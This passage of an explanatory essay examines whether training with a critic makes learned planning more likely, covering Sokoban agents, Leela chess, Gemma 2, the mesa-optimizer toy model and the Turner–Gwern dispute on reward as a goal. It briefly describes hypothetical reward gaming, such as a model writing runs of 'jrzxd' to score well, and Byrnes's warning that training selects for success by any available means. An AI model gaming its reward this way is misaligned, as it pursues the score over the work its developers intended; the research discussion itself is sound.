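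They tested both the pretrained base model and the version that Google had trained further to follow instructions. The later training refined planning that the base model could already do. Training to predict text can itself reward planning, because a model that anticipates how a line or a function will end can better predict the words that come before. Some planning can therefore develop before any reinforcement learning, with or without a critic.

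### Critics and planning side by side

The grid below sorts these cases by the role of a critic in training and by the result of the test for planning.

| Training | Evidence of planning | Tested without finding planning |
|---|---|---|
| Critic, no search | DRC agents in Sokoban | Fully connected LSTM in Sokoban, which gained nothing from extra time |
| Value network that guides a search | Leela's network in tactical chess puzzles | None of these cases |
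| No critic | Gemma 2 base model on some programming problems | Gemma 2 base model on rhymes |
| Not disclosed | Claude 3.5 Haiku on rhymes | None of these cases |

The entries in the right-hand column vary in strength. The LSTM failed a behavioral test, but nobody in these studies looked for a plan inside it. Gemma's result on rhymes comes from examining its internal states.

Planning appears in every row, so neither a critic nor search during training is necessary for it, at least in the limited form that Gemma showed. The first row also suggests that a critic is not sufficient. The DRC and LSTM agents learned the same game with the same kind of actor-critic training but differed in network design, and only the DRC agents made use of extra time. In the third row, the same model planned on one task and improvised on another, so whether it planned depended on the task.

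Comparing one row with another can't show whether a critic makes planning more or less likely, because too much else differs between them. Gemma has over a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest Sokoban agent and learned from text instead of a game. Leela's network learned to imitate tree-search results, which could teach it to look ahead regardless of what its value head contributed. The researchers also used different tests, and planning the last word of a line is much simpler than planning a route for four boxes.

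The Sokoban agents' critic shares a network with the policy, so training the critic also changes the layers in which Bush and colleagues found the plan. Removing the critic would take away both a baseline and a second source of training for those layers. If the agent then stopped planning, the result might not apply to a model like InstructGPT, whose critic was a separate network.

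## Does a critic make learned planning more likely?

A critic could make learned planning somewhat more likely, by making training less noisy or by shaping layers it shares with the policy. Researchers do not appear to have tested either effect in a chat model. Even without a critic, a reward for the whole answer favors early tokens that lead to a higher-scoring answer, which is a more basic problem for the usual argument that critics lead to planning.

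### The argument and its converse

The argument that a critic makes learned planning more likely appears mainly in online discussions of AI safety. In an early exchange about GPT-3, one participant proposed inserting long runs of a made-up word, "jrzxd", at random points in the middle of sentences in the training text, where the word appears nowhere else. The experimenter would then check whether the trained model predicts "jrzxd" more often than it really occurs. A model that did so would be making worse predictions now for the chance to predict a long run of repeats with near certainty. The participant thought an actor-critic model could learn to do this but GPT-3 could not, because nothing in GPT-3's training lets future reward influence the current token's probability.

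In general form, the argument has three premises:

1. Developers train chat models with a critic.
2. A critic makes training favor actions for their later effects.
3. A model trained in this way learns to plan.

Even if training with a critic always led to planning, a model trained without one might still learn to plan for some other reason, so the claim that it would not needs separate support.

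The participant was right about GPT-3. In pretraining the text is fixed, so a prediction cannot change what comes next. Suppose a run of "jrzxd" begins at 0.1% of positions. If the loss counts only whether the next word is "jrzxd", a model that gives it a probability of 0.1% has an average loss of about 0.008. Raising the probability to 10% increases the loss to about 0.108 without making the runs more frequent.

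But an actor-critic model that only predicted fixed text would have no reason to do this either. The incentive appears when the model writes the text itself and is rewarded for all of it. Suppose the reward for each token is its log probability under a fixed copy of the model. One hundred ordinary tokens might get −2 each, or −200 in total. A run of 100 "jrzxd"s might get −6.9 for the first and −0.01 for each of the others, or about −7.9 in total. Given enough samples, a model trained with REINFORCE would learn to write "jrzxd" without a critic.

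### Critics in 2022 and now

OpenAI very probably trained the first ChatGPT with a critic, but this can no longer be assumed of chat models in general. Shan and colleagues write that developers now often avoid learned value models. OpenAI has not said whether it trained its reasoning models with a critic.

Developers normally deploy only the policy, so the critic can affect planning only by changing the policy's weights during training. Some versions of the argument wrongly include a critic in the deployed system. For example, one participant in a later discussion thought that models trained with RLHF had a powerful critic during training and probably in deployment as well.

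### How an opening word can pay off without a critic

A discussion of ChatGPT gives a more realistic example than "jrzxd". Suppose a model begins 10% of its stories with "Once", 10% with "It" and 5% with "Happy". It follows "Once" with a generic story, which scores well, and "Happy" with a bad imitation of Tolstoy. The rewards below are invented.

| Opening word | Probability before training | Average reward of the story | Average advantage |
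|---|---|---|---|
| "Once" | 10% | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| "It" | 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| "Happy" | 5% | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Any other | 75% | 0.48 | −0.02 |

The average over all stories is 0.5. A critic that predicted 0.5 before the first word would give "Once" an average advantage of +0.3. RLOO would give it the same average, as the earlier proof about baselines implies. Both methods therefore favor "Once" because of what happens hundreds of tokens later.

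The shift can be large even with a KL penalty. If training could change only the opening word, the best policy with β = 0.1 would begin about 74% of its stories with "Once" and fewer than 0.1% with "Happy".

### How a critic could still matter

With λ below 1, the critic is more than a baseline, and its errors can change the average update in ways that work against planning. Suppose an early step in a solution raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7, but the critic keeps predicting 0.5 until the benefit becomes obvious 100 tokens later. At λ = 1, the step gets its full average advantage of +0.2, but at λ = 0.95 it gets only 0.2 × 0.95^100, or about 0.001. A critic with flattened values, as in the PPO experiments described earlier, could easily make this error. Bootstrapping from such a critic would give less credit to steps that prepare for something much later, which are the steps planning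 is supposed to produce.

A better reason to expect a critic to help is that it can reduce noise. Hong, Liu and colleagues point out in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) that learning from the reward for a whole attempt can be noisy when tasks are long and rewards are sparse. Suppose a preparatory step raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%. Measuring that difference with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 5,000 attempts with the step and 5,000 without it. An accurate critic would show this two-point rise in a single attempt. A developer with a limited budget might therefore be able to train the policy to take the step with a critic but not without one.

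The critic has to learn about the step from the same noisy rewards, though. It can reduce the number of attempts needed only by applying what it learned from other problems and earlier updates, and here it would have to be accurate to within about 0.02. In the Scale AI experiments, training with a critic did better when batches were small, but the advantage mostly disappeared with larger ones. Less noise helps the policy learn any behavior that earns reward, including simple habits. It favors planning in particular only if the task rewards planning and noise was preventing the policy from learning it.

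A critic can encourage learned planning more directly when it shares a network with the policy. To predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, the shared layers need to represent features of the text that indicate how the answer will turn out. The policy can then use those features to choose tokens. This might have happened in OpenAI's 2019 work, which used a shared network, but InstructGPT's critic was a separate network.

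One could test the idea by training two copies of the same network with the same critic, but stopping the critic's errors from changing the shared layers in one copy. Both policies would get a baseline, so a difference in their internal planning would be evidence that the value head had shaped it. The Sokoban studies did not make this comparison.

### Learning a good opening without planning the story

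The "Once" policy shows that a model can learn to take an action because of its later effects without learning to plan. Training compared the two openings across thousands of sampled stories and adjusted the weights to favor "Once". The trained policy can therefore start with "Once" without representing the rest of the story or comparing it with the story that "Happy" would have led to.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the search that produced its shape. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* also separates the process that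 shapes an agent in training from the agent's own choice of actions, which is all that continues after training stops.

It is hard to tell from behavior alone whether a model is planning or following a habit. Researchers could tell the story-writing model that a Tolstoy scholar will judge its next story, then see whether it drops "Once". A model that keeps the word is probably following a habit, but one that drops it may have anticipated how the story would be received, or may have learned a second habit for prompts that mention Tolstoy. To distinguish between those two explanations, researchers would need to intervene on the model's internal states, as Anthropic did to study rhymes in Claude.

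Good value estimates can make planning unnecessary. Chess endgame tables, which computers build by working backward from final positions, list the result of every position with only a few pieces and the number of moves needed to reach it. A player with the table can play perfectly by comparing the positions one move away, even if checkmate is 50 moves off. A policy with very accurate value estimates would likewise gain less from looking further ahead. Real critics are far less accurate than an endgame table, but better value estimates do not always favor more planning.

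### When it pays a network to search

Hubinger and colleagues also ask what would lead training to produce a network that searches. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and they illustrate the trade-off with a simple model. Suppose a task has N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Training supplies P bits of "optimization power", where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) of them, and training spends the rest on ready-made rules, divided among the N situations. The total available in each situation is

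(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training is assumed to find the x that makes this total largest. The table uses an invented cost of f(x) = x².

| Training power P | Kinds of situation N | Search by the network, x | Ready-made rules per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 97.5 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 300 | 40 | 17.3 | 0 |

With more kinds of situation, ready-made rules become less useful and search becomes more useful. A critic might raise P by making each training step more effective, though it does not appear in the formula itself. In the third row, doubling P improves the rules but leaves the amount of search unchanged, because the best x depends only on N once training is powerful enough to reach it. In the last row, training is not powerful enough to reach the best x, so extra power would increase the amount of search. On this model, a critic makes internal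 search more likely only when training would otherwise be too weak to produce it.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, so it cannot show which of these cases applies to a chat model. They also list other conditions that might favor learned search: a training bias toward compact solutions, a large enough network, and somewhere to store intermediate results. A reasoning model can store intermediate results in its chain of thought, and R1 learned to do this without a critic.

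Their conclusion does not depend on a critic. They expect that building tree search into a system could reduce the benefit of learning to search, because the program already searches. If so, using a value network in a built-in search, as AlphaZero does, might make learned planning less likely rather than more likely. Still, Leela's network learned to look ahead even though the program has built-in search, perhaps because the network was also learning to predict the search's results.

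### Planning learned from text

A language model can learn to plan without a critic, as the planning found in Gemma 2's base model shows. Google trained that model to predict text, with no reward for finished answers and therefore nothing for a critic to predict.

Although GPT-3's training text is fixed, the model can gain by computing something early that will be useful for later predictions, because a mistake at a later token also leads training to adjust the earlier computation that contributed to it. The model still cannot gain by changing its prediction to a word that is unlikely to come next.

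Learning to predict text can also reward look-ahead, because people planned much of that text. The same exchange about GPT-3 gave the example of a model trained to predict the chess moves of a program that uses tree search. If the program gives up a knight because it has found a forced win three moves later, a model that can find the win will predict the sacrifice more accurately. A model might instead memorize common patterns, but those will fail in some unfamiliar positions. Training the same network with the same algorithm on randomly generated text would not reward look-ahead.

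Gemma's plans were short, so planning over hundreds of steps might still require a critic. Existing studies of language models do not test this. Success on long tasks without a critic would not settle the question either, since GRPO matched PPO on terminal tasks at the largest batch size, but nobody examined those models for plans.

### Turner and Gwern on reward

A related dispute is about what trained models aim for. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward does not usually become a trained agent's main goal. If a person rewards an agent for putting trash in a can, training strengthens the computations that led the agent to do it, such as recognizing trash. Those computations don't have to refer to the reward.

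Turner considers the objection that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain place, which also contains the only red object. Training then selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for earning reward, so selection alone doesn't show which goal the agent will have.

This conclusion does not depend on a critic. Turner says the essay applies to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, and only PPO normally uses a critic. The conclusion is also compatible with planning, because an agent could plan elaborate ways to collect trash without caring about reward. Turner acknowledges that he had not analyzed how starting from a pretrained language model, as chat models do, changes the outcome.

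The pseudonymous writer Gwern disagreed. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. AlphaZero is his main example of explicit planning. As its search grows, it reaches the ends of more games, and the true results replace the network's estimates. Such programs will give up pieces or territory to make a win safer, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

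Turner replied that his essay was about policy gradient methods, and that AlphaZero mainly searches for positions its value network rates highly. Both are partly right. Early in a game, nearly all the positions AlphaZero examines in 800 simulations are unfinished, so the network's estimates largely decide the move. Near the end, actual results have more influence. In either case, the explicit planning comes from AlphaZero's search, which PPO does not have.

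Gwern also argued that a simple training method can produce a more sophisticated procedure inside the network. Suppose there are two levers, and the left one usually gives a reward. A network with no input, trained by REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the rewards switch to the right. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input, and is trained through many such switches, can learn to change levers after perhaps five failures, with no further change to its weights.

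Five is a reasonable number if the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. Each failure then multiplies the odds that the levers have switched by four, so five failures multiply them by 1,024, enough to outweigh initial odds of 1 to 500.

REINFORCE has no critic in either case, so the improvement comes from the network's memory and its experience of switches. But the example shows adaptation more clearly than planning. Gwern notes that a one-line rule for counting rewards could replace the recurrent network, and that rule would not simulate future steps.

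### Byrnes on agents with a built-in critic

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes thinks a critic matters, but in a different role from the one it has in PPO. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes agents that are designed to plan, using a learned world model, a learned value function, and code that chooses actions by their predicted consequences. If training does not build in a world model, he writes, planning "might or might not happen", depending on details of the network.

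In his later essay *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts that the most dangerous future AI will use "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". He expects it to have more in common with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game, than with language models. The agent he describes uses its critic to judge imagined futures and could not choose between them without it. PPO is also an actor-critic method, so a reader could easily mistake his prediction for a description of ChatGPT. However, removing PPO's separate critic after training does not change what the policy writes.

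*Human preferences as RL critic values* takes a similar view of the brain, suggesting that a critic may largely govern human behavior and could do the same in a brain-like AI. *Planning without Search* (2025) applies part of this idea to language models by training a critic to predict the likely outcomes of a proposed action. A language model receives those predictions as text before acting. The method does not train the language model itself, but the combined system can plan with the critic's help.

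Byrnes thinks today's language models get their abilities mainly from imitating people. He illustrates this with admittedly made-up numbers, in which a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is 10^−50 before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after reinforcement learning on automatically checked problems. In this example, pretraining accounts for about 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten by which the chance improves. A critic in the later stages could influence only the remaining 2.5, but those raise the chance from 0.1% to 30%.

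He also warns that the balance could change as developers train more on automatically checked tasks, because such training selects for success by any available means. That concern applies even without a critic, since developers can do this training with GRPO.
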